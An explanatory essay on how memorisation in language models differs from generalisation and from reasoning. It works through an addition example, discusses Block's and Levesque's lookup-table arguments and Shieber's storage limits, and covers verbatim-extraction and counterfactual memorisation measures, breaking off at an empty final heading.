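# Memorisation in language models as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and how it differs from generalising and from working out an answer

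## Three ways to reach a right answer, shown with addition

In research on language models, memorisation means storing particular items from the training material so that the model can later reproduce them. Researchers usually contrast it with generalisation, which is success on inputs that were not in the training material. Others contrast it with reasoning, which is working out an answer in steps. Some of the long-running dispute over what language models can do comes from treating these two contrasts as the same. Adding two numbers is enough to show how they differ.

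### What a language model is

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. To write a reply, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

Nearly all language models are neural networks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple processing units, in which each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. Large models have billions of weights, which an algorithm sets during training. Developers run the network over an enormous collection of documents, the training data, and at each point compare its probabilities for the next token with the token that actually follows. The loss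 measures how bad the prediction was. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives about 0.69, and 1 in 100 gives about 4.6. The algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorisation in large language models, describes two stages that follow next-token prediction, in which developers train the model on sample answers to prompts and then on people's ratings of its answers.

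The loss depends only on the output, so two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, however they compute them.

To describe what does go on there, researchers speak of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network has come to detect and that its later layers can use. In a network for images it might be an edge, or further in, a face. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, found features that respond to a single word and others that respond to a sentiment or a step in an argument. (The word also has a looser use, for any property of an input, whether or not a network detects it.)

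A low loss on the training data could mean that the network has learned regularities or that it has stored its examples. Developers therefore keep some data back. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives the standard division into training data, which the system receives while its weights are still changing, and test data, which it receives only afterwards. A test on data kept back in this way is called a held-out test.

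### Adding numbers from 0 to 99

There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, counting 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 as different pairs. In this example, 3,000 pairs chosen at random, with their sums, are the training data. The other 7,000, including 47 + 38, are held back. Three hypothetical systems each answer all 3,000 training pairs correctly.

System A is a lookup table, which stores a list of pairs and returns the sum recorded for each. It has no entry for 47 + 38, and even its entries for 47 + 37 or 38 + 47 are no help, because nothing in the list connects one entry with another. Its best guess is 99, the most common sum, which 100 of the 10,000 pairs produce (0 + 99, 1 + 98 and so on up to 99 + 0). System A is therefore right on about 1% of the held-back pairs, or about 70 out of 7,000. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writing about how models recall facts, use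 the same limit to define a pure memorisation task as one where earlier examples help with a new one only by showing how common each output is. Addition is not such a task, because its examples do bear on one another, but System A makes no use of those connections.

A real network in System A's position would probably give a less sensible answer than 99. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had memorised arbitrary labels for images gave highly confident answers on new images, and those answers depended on the networks' random initial weights. By analogy, one network might answer 61 for 47 + 38 and another, with different initial weights, might answer 112, each with a probability close to 1. The analogy is loose because those labels were random by design, and it is an open question whether the facts stored in language models behave in the same way.

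System B has two parts. The first estimates the sum to within ten consecutive numbers. It might round both numbers to the nearest multiple of five, which turns 47 + 38 into 45 + 40, or 85. Rounding moves each number by at most two, so the true sum is within four of 85 and therefore in the range 80 to 89. The rounded sum equals the true one here only by coincidence. The second part looks up the two last digits in a table of 100 entries, where 7 and 8 give 5. The only number from 80 to 89 that ends in 5 is 85, so that is the answer. For 46 + 38 the estimate is the same, but the table gives 4, so the answer is 84. Ten consecutive whole numbers always contain exactly one with each last digit, so this method is always right if the true sum is in the estimated range. System B gets all 7,000 held-back pairs right.

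It can fill its table from 3,000 examples because each combination of last digits occurs in 100 of the 10,000 pairs, and so in about 30 of the training pairs. Training didn't include 47 + 38, but 17 + 28 or 57 + 8 would have supplied the same entry, the one for 7 and 8. Each line in System A's list, by contrast, comes from a single example and can be used only for that input.

System C adds column by column, as taught at school. It adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1. Then it adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. System C also gets all 7,000 held-back pairs right. The carried 1 is an intermediate result, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, but System C needs it to add the tens. A method, or procedure, is a sequence of steps like this that works for many inputs and uses intermediate results to reach the output.

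### What a perfect score leaves open

All three systems score equally well on the training pairs. The held-out test shows that System A does not generalise, and Freeborn uses withheld pairs for the same purpose in a similar task, addition that keeps only the remainder after division by 113. Systems B and C both generalise and get the same score on the held-out test, although only System C carries. A score of 7,000 out of 7,000 therefore doesn't show that a system has learned the school method. System B reaches that score with a small table and a heuristic, a simple rule that narrows the answer down without computing it in full.

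System B is close to what Lindsey and colleagues found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds two-digit numbers. Researchers disagree about whether language models in general add by a procedure or by a collection of patterns, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes findings on both sides.

Longer numbers do distinguish System B from System C. To add 4,747 + 3,838, System C goes through the same steps twice. It writes 5 and carries 1, writes 8, then does both again to get 8,585. System B still finds the last digit but has trouble with the estimate. Numbers below 100 round to only 21 different multiples of five, few enough for a stored list of their sums. Four-digit numbers round to about 2,000, and adding the rounded numbers, 4,745 + 3,840, is just another long addition. Nothing in System B's training helps it place a total in a range that now runs to nearly 20,000.

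Failure on longer numbers does not prove that a system lacks a method. System C can add longer numbers because it repeats its steps for every column. A network could learn to carry from the units to the tens but have no way to continue to a third column. It would fail on 4,747 + 3,838 even though it uses a method to add two-digit numbers.

System C gets 7 + 8 = 15 from a table of one-digit sums, again with 100 entries. This is as much a lookup table as System A's. System B's table is nearly the same as System C's, but without the carry. System C could instead count up eight steps from seven, but it would then need the order of the numbers stored. A method has to start from something, and that is usually memorised. Whether System C memorised or calculated therefore depends on which part of the work is meant.

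Children also memorise multiplication tables, although a principle generates every entry. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* notes that it is unclear whether this helps them with the principle or only saves effort when a larger problem includes 7 × 8. Freeborn accepts that lookup tables can be a good way to make reliable predictions in a narrow domain, and that one system may combine memorisation of some cases with real regularities.

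### Two questions in one word

"The model memorised the answer" can be a claim about success, meaning that the model is right on this input because the input was in its training data, and would probably be wrong on a similar unseen input. It can also be a claim about production, meaning that the output came straight from a stored link to that input, without intermediate steps of the kind that other inputs share. Both claims are true of System A, which may be why people have used one word for both. System B needs the two claims kept separate, because it succeeds on unseen pairs but takes every last digit from a table.

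A system can also use a method and still fail on an unseen input. Suppose no column in the training pairs had a 7 above an 8. System C would then carry out the school method on 47 + 38 but get the wrong answer, because its table would have no entry for 7 + 8. If System A had all 10,000 pairs on its list, it would never make a mistake in this range, but there would be no unseen pairs left to test it on. Testing language models raises a similar worry, because their training data includes much of the public web.

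So there are two questions, and they need separate answers. Does the system succeed on unseen inputs? How does it produce the output?

Success on unseen inputs comes in degrees. If System A is given the rule that the order of the two numbers does not matter, it can answer 47 + 38 whenever 38 + 47 is on its list. This raises the share of held-back pairs it can answer from 1% to about 30%, and it would be odd to insist that the system either still memorises or has now stopped. Hartmann and colleagues treat memorisation as learning that involves little generalisation, and they accept that there is no clear line between the two. A model can also memorise and generalise at the same time. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) compares a model's scores on familiar and held-out sequences from a known grammar. If both scores improve together,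 the model is learning the grammar. If the score on familiar sequences improves beyond what complete knowledge of the grammar would allow, the excess must come from memory of those particular sequences. Most formal definitions of memorisation, of which *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) lists several, also concern the relation between a model's output and its training data.

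It is harder to tell from outside how a system produces its output. Hartmann and colleagues describe a model whose training documents include the facts that a person is a student of a certain professor and that the professor teaches at a certain university. If the model correctly answers where the student studies, it may have combined the two facts or seen the answer stated explicitly in training, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

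Changing one table entry in each of the three systems and checking which sums go wrong can separate Systems B and C, which no held-out pair could do. In System A, a wrong entry spoils one pair. In System B, a wrong entry for the last digits 7 and 8 spoils the 100 pairs that end in those digits in that order. In System C, a wrong entry for 7 + 8 spoils 199 pairs, because the method uses the same entry for the units and the tens, so both 47 + 38 and 73 + 81 go wrong. Researchers who study the internals of real networks try similar interventions, though nothing in a network is labelled as a table entry.

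### Test scores and failures

People use test scores to predict how a model will do on new cases, but a score can mislead when test items have ended up in the training data, which is called data contamination. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compares the problem to an exam that reuses old questions: a good mark may reflect learning or just a good memory, and only different questions on the same material can show which. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers neither track nor disclose contamination, though it can raise a score considerably. For example, System A would score about 80% on a test of 500 sums if 400 came from its training pairs, and a reader might conclude that it can add but sometimes makes mistakes.

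Contamination of this sort is one reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the main tests of programming ability, which asks a model to repair 500 real faults in public software. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports faults in the tests themselves, and also that all the leading models examined (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the human repair, or the wording of the problem, for some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number. This proves that some of the material was in the models' training data, but not that every repair they made was recalled. OpenAI compared the models to students who have seen the exam paper, who will do better even if they did not learn the answers by heart.

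Knowing how a system produces its answers also helps to predict where it will go wrong. System A fails on anything off its list, System B fails when the numbers are too large for its estimate, and System C fails wherever its table has an error. Language models have failed in the same way as System A on well-known brainteasers. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* recounts that when researchers altered the puzzles to make the logic much simpler, models often still gave the answer to the famous version. The essay also argues that a stored answer may cause errors on puzzles that closely resemble the famous one while leaving the model's handling of other problems largely unchanged.

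## Memorisation defined as a direct mapping, and its contrast with applying a method

A direct mapping is a learned link from features of an input to a particular output, without intermediate steps that other inputs share. A lookup table such as System A's is the simplest form. Many researchers mean something like this when they write that a model memorises. However, they contrast memorising with different things, and the same system can count as memorising under one contrast and not under another.

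### Facts that no rule predicts

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind came to their definition after trying, with only partial success, to explain how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They treat fact lookup as a function from a set of entities to one or more kinds of fact. For example, a function for sports facts would take an athlete's name and return their sport and team. Examples of such a function teach a learner very little about other cases. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is almost no help in working out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. Given an unfamiliar name, a learner can at best guess a common answer, using only base rates, the overall frequency of each output. A task is pure memorisation if nothing beyond base rates carries over to new cases, whereas in a generalisation task, earlier examples support rules that help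 with new ones.

The team explain the difference with two kinds of feature. A microfeature, such as being the name "Michael Jordan", fits only one input or a few closely related ones. A macrofeature is shared by many inputs. They illustrate this with two sets of blue and red points. In one set they gave each point a random colour, so a learner has to remember every point. In the other, the points form a checkerboard of nine clusters, and a learner that detects which cluster a new point is in can give it the colour of its neighbours. Membership of a cluster is therefore a macrofeature relevant to the task. Some macrofeatures are irrelevant. Many athletes have the first name George, for example, but the name is little guide to their sport. A pure memorisation task is one without relevant macrofeatures. For this definition to work, properties that already contain the answer cannot count as relevant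 macrofeatures. "Plays basketball" is true of many athletes and predicts their sport perfectly, but a model can use that property only after it has looked up the sport.

Few real tasks are so pure. English plurals usually add "s", but a speaker simply has to know that "child" becomes "children". The team call this memorisation with rules of thumb. It also covers facts that go together. If nearly all blue points are circles and nearly all red points are crosses, a learner can store colour and shape together in less space than separately, even when a point's position predicts neither. The athletes probably belong here too, since part of a name is sometimes a clue to the sport. Exceptions in such tasks differ from chance outcomes because "children" is always the correct plural and a learner must know that word to perform perfectly, whereas a learner predicting coin tosses can do no better than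 state the right probabilities.

All these definitions classify tasks by how their inputs and outputs are related, whatever system is working on them. One can sometimes infer the mechanism from the type of task. If a model does far better than base rates on a pure memorisation task, it must have stored the answers. But a system can also look up answers in a generalisation task, as System A does with addition. To claim that a model memorised its answer to an addition problem, one therefore needs a definition that applies to the mechanism.

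### Answers, rules and algorithms

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) define memorisation as storing vast numbers of input–output pairs, in contrast with using a robust, reusable algorithm, as children do when they learn to add in columns. They concluded that the models they studied did neither, and instead combined many heuristics to do arithmetic. One heuristic favours the answers between 150 and 180 whenever the result of a subtraction lies in that range. This covers about 26,000 subtractions among whole numbers up to 1,000, so the heuristic is hardly a stored answer, and it is not a procedure for subtracting either. Nikankin and colleagues still describe the heuristics as memorised rules, which is reasonable because the network holds them in its weights. But a memorised rule, unlike a memorised pair, can help with a problem the model has never seen.

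*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, comprehension and reasoning. It defines memorisation narrowly, as the ability to reproduce almost exactly a sequence of tokens that the model has seen before. This ability usually fails if the wording of the prompt changes much. Comprehension is the use of learned associations that survive a paraphrase. Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps. In the paper's notation, a system that receives an input x computes a first state s₁ = f₁(x), then s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, and stops at the first state that meets a condition H(x, s). A series of steps counts as reasoning only if the choice of the next step and the decision to stop both depend on what the system has found so far.

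Nwadike and colleagues illustrate each category with questions from published tests. Naming the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof ("appeal to ignorance") requires having seen the term before. When a question asks where Sammy should go if he wants to be where the people are, the link between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to choose the right option. A question about the flaw in a research report requires trying out several interpretations. A question can also change category as the model is trained. After seeing three school mathematics problems of one type, a model may have to reason about the fourth, but after 10,000 it may only need to apply a familiar pattern. Nwadike and colleagues' categories therefore depend on the model's training as well as the question, whereas the DeepMind definition depends only on the task.

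The schemes differ in how they classify a direct mapping that generalises. Suppose a classifier for the checkerboard detects a point's cluster and returns the colour stored for that cluster. It needs nine stored links, and it gives the right colour for points that were not in its training data. For the DeepMind team, this is a generalisation task. Nwadike and colleagues would class the classifier's ability as comprehension. It fits neither side of the contrast that Nikankin and colleagues draw, and most resembles one of their heuristics. It is still a direct mapping, because it goes straight from a feature to an output. If memorisation meant any direct mapping, this classifier would count as a memoriser even though it succeeds on new inputs. It is clearer to say that it maps directly from macrofeatures, while System A maps directly from microfeatures.

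Definitions also differ on how to classify short procedures. Some small networks fit their training examples first and succeed on new ones only much later, a pattern called grokking. Nwadike and colleagues count this as comprehension. Yet Nikankin and colleagues cite studies that found mathematical algorithms in small networks trained on addition with remainders, one of the standard settings for grokking. Such a network could therefore have an algorithm by Nikankin and colleagues' definition but only associations by Nwadike and colleagues'. System C raises the same problem. When it adds two-digit numbers, it always works through exactly two columns, so it needs no test for when to stop. It still has a method in the ordinary sense, with an intermediate result, the carry, that many sums share. Requiring a method to involve open-ended search would exclude much of school arithmetic.

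### Any network as a sum of tables

So far the contrast between a table and a method looks clear enough for simple cases. The DeepMind team point out a difficulty, which concerns the neurons of a network, its simple processing units. Suppose that a neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and some other number for each remaining athlete. One can describe it exactly as

3 × [the input is LeBron James] + 1 × [the input is Aaron Judge] + …

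where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. This is a lookup table. A layer adds up the outputs of its neurons with certain weights, and a weighted sum of tables over the same inputs is another table. For a network whose output is the sum of its neurons' outputs aₙ(x), each multiplied by a weight wₙ, the rewriting is

output(x) = Σₙ wₙ aₙ(x) = Σᵢ (Σₙ wₙ aₙ(i)) × [x = i]

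where i runs over all the possible inputs. The expression in round brackets is the table's entry for input i.

The rewriting works for networks that generalise as well as for those that memorise, as long as the set of inputs is finite. One can always choose a finite set, such as the 70,000 images in a standard collection of handwritten digits. In System C, over the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, the carry becomes a table of 4,500 ones and 5,500 zeros. This table describes the carry exactly but is nearly useless, because "the last digits add up to ten or more" gives the same information in one line. According to the DeepMind team, tables inside a generalising network may have such shorter descriptions in terms of macrofeatures. They argue that in a network that solves a pure memorisation task, the tables are the only description available, because there are no relevant macrofeatures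 to summarise them.

For any finite set of inputs, a lookup table can give the same answers as a method. Someone who saw all the answers and nothing else could not tell whether the table or the method had produced them.

### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block had used a table of this kind decades earlier, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), to argue against the idea that intelligence depends only on behaviour. He starts from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour-long test. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every one in which one party responds sensibly. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies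 with C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine has a sensible reply to whatever the judge types, but all it does is look replies up. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster" and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not to its internal processes. The machine is an example of memorisation whichever view is right.

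Block also considers the objection that the list would be too long. He supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation has about 100 of them. That makes 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. That is a fair answer when the claim is about a concept, but someone who wants to know what an actual computer is doing can dismiss any explanation that needs more storage than the computer has.

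### Levesque's books

*Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, describes a person in a room who cannot add. People outside hand in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person consults a book and hands back the sums. The argument centres on the size of the book, and Levesque uses addition because it is much easier to analyse than conversation.

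Book A is a lookup table. The first number on the list selects a chapter, the second selects a section of that chapter, and so on to the twentieth, where the book gives the sum. Each of the twenty numbers can take 10^10 values, so Book A needs 10^200 entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at 10^100, so each atom would have to hold 10^100 sums. A shorter book would not solve the problem, because one with 10^20 of the sums would have only a 1 in 10^180 chance of containing a random list.

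Book B is more like a pamphlet. It contains a 10 × 10 table of the sums of single digits, and four short procedures:

- PROC1 looks up two digits in the table.
- PROC2 adds a digit to a three-digit number with three lookups. To add 7 to 385, the person looks up 7 and 5 to get 12, then 1 and 8 to get 09, then 3 and 0 to get 03, and reads off 392.
- PROC3 uses PROC2 twenty times, to add up one column of the list.
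- PROC4 works through the ten columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each total and carrying the rest into the next column.

That comes to 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries. Levesque holds that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they never realise they are adding. He agrees that a person with Book A would only be looking up answers, but Book A cannot exist.

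A method can use a large table, as two more of Levesque's books show. Book D works like Book B but takes the digits two at a time, with a 100 × 100 table. This is addition in base 100, and it might suit people with better memories. Book C uses a device that stores the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, which he considers to be at the very limit of what anyone could build. The person still has to add the twenty numbers one at a time and keep a running total, and Levesque counts this as addition too, in base 10^10.

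But if the task were to add only two ten-digit numbers, the same table would give the answer in one step, and Levesque would no longer say that its user could add. To add twenty numbers, the user needs a procedure to combine the table's entries, and that procedure would work just as well for twenty-one, whereas a user adding two numbers only looks up the answer and has no procedure to extend.

### How long a table could last

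Levesque's calculation is about sums, and he admits that for conversation the argument can only be loose. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber, also a computer scientist, had already tried to calculate how much conversation a table could cover if it filled the universe. He assumes one bit of storage in each smallest volume that physics permits, about 10^-35 metres across, and gets fewer than 10^184 bits for the accessible universe. He rounds this up to 10^200.

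English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. A conversation of n characters therefore has around 2ⁿ likely versions, and a table that covers them all needs at least that many bits. A table of 10^200 bits could cover conversations of up to about 670 characters, or some 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at an ordinary speaking rate. Because the requirement doubles with every character, even 10^1200 bits would cover only about 800 words.

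A later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), lowers the time limit further. Data stored on the far side of the universe is useless if it arrives after the conversation has ended, and accounting for this lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. If the amount of information a region can hold depends on its surface area, as work on quantum gravity suggests, the limit is about 18 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a terabit in every cubic centimetre, the limit would be less than six seconds.

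These limits apply only to a table that has a reply ready for everything. A judge sees only a few conversations, and storing replies to those takes very little space if they are known in advance. Shieber therefore needs random sampling to argue from the conversations a judge has tried to all the ones the judge might have tried. If a system can handle less than half of all possible tests, the probability that it gives sensible replies in more than three quarters of k randomly chosen tests is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. The calculation does not apply if the test questions are already in the system's storage, and contamination raises the same worry for language models.

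Levesque and Shieber make it very hard to believe that any real system holds a conversation, or adds long lists of numbers, from a complete table. Block himself, however, suggested a hybrid machine with a fairly small number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks, which might do as well as most people would in a long and boring test. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) requires the table to be exhaustive and not to depend on vaguely imagined tricks. That rule is sensible for the philosophical argument, but in language models a mixture of stored answers and heuristics is a serious possibility, and arguments about the size of the universe do not exclude it.

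### Marks of a method

Some properties distinguish a table from a method, but identifying them takes more than the answers to a fixed set of questions. The systems from the addition example illustrate these properties. In the table below, System A has a complete list of sums, and System B stores the sums of its rounded numbers as well as its last digits.

| | Entries for numbers up to 99 | Entries for numbers up to 9,999 | Intermediate results that other sums share | Longer numbers |
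|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10,000 | 100 million | None | Needs a new list |
| System B | 541 | About 4 million | An estimate and a last digit, found separately | Needs new estimates |
| System C | 100 | 100 | A carry, used in the next column | Repeats the same steps |

Levesque's and Shieber's arguments depend on how much storage a table needs. A table needs an entry for each case, and the number of cases usually grows exponentially with the length of the input. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes the same objection to conversation by lookup table, which works but needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Theoretical work on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, finds a similar dependence on the number of cases. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*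 (2025) gives a size at which a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can memorise a suitable set of N cases, and that size increases with N. A network of that size is sufficient, but a smaller one might be enough if the cases follow a pattern. Addition follows a rule, so a short set of instructions can replace a table of sums, but random outputs have no rule that could replace their table.

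One of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied has 8 billion weights, which hold about 1.3 × 10^11 bits at 16 bits each. A table of all the sums of two numbers below 1,000 would take up about 11 million bits, less than 0.01% of this, so the model's storage limit doesn't rule out such a table. A table for numbers below a million would need about 160 times as many bits as the model has. If such a model could add random six-digit numbers reliably, one could rule out a complete table without looking inside the model.

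Shared intermediate results are closer to what people mean by a method. Book B uses the same 100 table entries and the same kinds of running total for a huge number of lists, while Book A has a separate path to each sum. But finding a shared feature inside a network is not enough, because the feature must also affect the output. The DeepMind team found that the part of the model that recalls an athlete's sport still carries information such as whether the first name is George, which has little bearing on the answer. Researchers can test an intermediate result by changing it and seeing whether the answers that should depend on it change accordingly.

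This property also comes in degrees. System B uses two direct mappings, one to an estimate and one to a last digit, and a single step combines the results. Many sums share the same estimate or the same last digit, but neither result is used to produce the other. This could be called a very short method or a pair of heuristics, and the choice matters little as long as it is clear what the system does.

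For Levesque, the deciding test is whether a procedure extends to longer inputs. Book B only covers lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, but he thinks we credit its user with knowing how to add because one more page would extend it to lists of any size. Success on inputs much longer than any in training is therefore strong evidence of a method. Failure is weaker evidence against one, since a network may have a method but no way to repeat it. For some tasks, it is unclear what a longer input would be. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* doubts whether it makes sense to extend the Turing Test to conversations of any length, because human conversations are finite.

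None of these properties can show which method a system uses. Block describes a computer that simulates a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body. It could run for a decade with the same apparatus it needs for an hour, and it produces real intermediate results. In Block's view, it is calculating particle paths and not doing philosophy.

### Whether a single pass is "just a mapping"

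A language model produces each token by passing the text once through its layers. With the same weights, the same text always gives the same probabilities for the next token. So one might object that the model only ever maps inputs to outputs, and that asking whether a single pass uses a method makes no sense.

In that sense of "mapping", the objection is true of everything that computes a function. Book B and a pocket calculator both map each list of numbers to one sum. The word covers only which output goes with which input, not how the system gets from one to the other. A direct mapping is narrower, because it excludes intermediate steps that other inputs share.

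A single pass can include such steps, since each layer works on the results of the layers before it. Nwadike and colleagues accept that a transformer can apply a fixed sequence of functions in one pass, but doubt that it can continue for as many steps as a problem needs. By their definition a single pass does not reason, but it could still carry the 1 when adding 47 and 38.

A model with several layers doesn't necessarily use them in this way. The DeepMind team isolated a five-layer part of the model that recalls which sport an athlete plays. They argue that, to the extent that this task is pure memorisation, the intermediate states in those layers need not represent anything more general than weighted combinations of individual athletes.

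## Definitions that compare a model with its training data

Finding out whether an output comes from a direct mapping requires looking inside the model. Most researchers who measure memorisation instead compare the output with the training text, and leave open how the model produced it. Hartmann and colleagues give a practical reason for this. Whatever a model has retained from its training data must be somewhere in its weights, but listing all of it would amount to a complete account of what the model has learned.

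In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to a definition under which a language model has memorised a piece of text if its most probable next token is the correct one, because this measures only accuracy on the training data. Systems A, B and C would all score 100% on their 3,000 training pairs, although only System A stored the pairs.

Four better-known definitions add a further condition: a long exact match, a comparison with models that never saw the text, a limit on the length of the prompt, or a comparison with a reference model. (There are also more specialised measures, such as distributional memorisation, which relates a model's probabilities to how often phrases occur in its training data, and an inconsistency score for altered puzzles.)

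### Continuing a passage word for word

In a test of verbatim extraction, a researcher gives the model the first part of a training passage (the prefix) and checks whether it continues with the rest (the suffix) word for word. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) states the condition token by token. For a prefix p and a suffix made up of the tokens s₁ to sₗ, it is

sᵢ = argmaxᵥ P(v | p, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) for every i

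The right token must be the most probable one at every position. This assumes greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token.

Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the probability of producing a whole suffix is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the suffix has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Greedy decoding would produce this suffix every time. Random sampling would produce it about once in 200 attempts, and would need about 580 attempts for a 95% chance of producing it at least once. One of the variants listed in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore specifies both a number of attempts and a minimum probability of success.

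Extraction is usually treated as evidence of storage because a long, unusual passage could hardly have come from anywhere else. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) calls this uncontroversial. But the argument is weaker for passages that are shorter or easier to predict, and Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much weaker in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had seen in training and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. Given a prefix of 50 tokens, the model produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the seen passages. The rate for unseen passages was about 1.84%, roughly a quarter as high, and none of that can be memorisation. Testing with a longer suffix finds fewer passages, but makes each match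 much better evidence of memorisation. With suffixes of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single unseen passage that the model completed turned out not to be truly unseen.

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. They give each passage a score, such as the probability of its suffix, and do the same for N similar passages that the model never saw. For a passage s, they calculate

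p(s) = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the passage being tested, p(s) is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A researcher who accepts a 1% risk of error for each passage can then conclude that the model memorised the tested passage. A passage that fails the test may still be memorised, because a different prompt might make the model produce it. The test also avoids counting a passage as memorised just because the prompt tells the model to repeat it, since models copy seen and unseen text equally well and the scores would be similar.

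A passage can count as memorised and still be practically impossible to extract. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on older books and on newer ones by the same writers, published after the model's training data ended. They excluded quotations of older works from the newer books, such as lines of Poe's "The Raven" in a recent *Hunger Games* novel. The most predictable 50-token suffixes that remained in the newer books had probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Judged against these probabilities, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing, which at a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the book was in passages that would probably appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore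 reserve "extractable memorisation" for text that counts as memorised by this comparison and that the model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts.

### Leaving one document out

Counterfactual memorisation compares models that saw a document with models that did not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training document x as

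mem(x) = E[M(f, x) | x in the training set] − E[M(f, x) | x not in the training set]

where f is a trained model, M is its performance on x and E is an average over random training sets and training runs. They measure performance as the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly.

If the training set includes 47 + 38, System A answers it correctly. If it doesn't, System A guesses 99, so its score for this example is 1 − 0 = 1. Systems B and C are right in both cases, so their scores are 1 − 1 = 0.

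Retraining a model for every document would take far too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of the documents. For any one document, about 100 models had been trained on it and 300 had not, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document in a collection. The models had about 112 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly its weights), far fewer than current chatbots, and went through their data 60 times. The computation required is still a serious limitation, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a measure for the same purpose that needs less of it.

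In a collection of news articles, a report in capital letters scored 0.65 and an article about a suspended student scored 0.28. A stock-market notice written from a template scored 0.04, because the models could learn the template from the many other documents that used it. Some of the hardest documents also had low scores, because even the models trained on them had not learned them well.

Duplicates lower the score too. Suppose one copy of a document is enough to raise accuracy from 30% to 90%, and each copy has a one-in-four chance of being in a model's training set. If there are k copies, the probability that a model trained without one of them was also trained without all the others is 0.75^(k−1). The score for each copy is therefore 0.6 × 0.75^(k−1), which is 0.6 for a single copy, 0.19 for five and less than 0.05 for ten. Among the roughly 38,000 articles with near-duplicates, Zhang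 and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the score and the number of near-duplicates.

Duplicates have the opposite effect on extraction. Xiong and colleagues cite a finding that models trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on deduplicated data. These results are compatible because extraction measures what a model can reproduce, while counterfactual memorisation measures how much its behaviour depends on one training document. Zhang and colleagues chose their definition to exclude common knowledge, such as their example "Paris is a city in France".

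### Why rare examples may need storing

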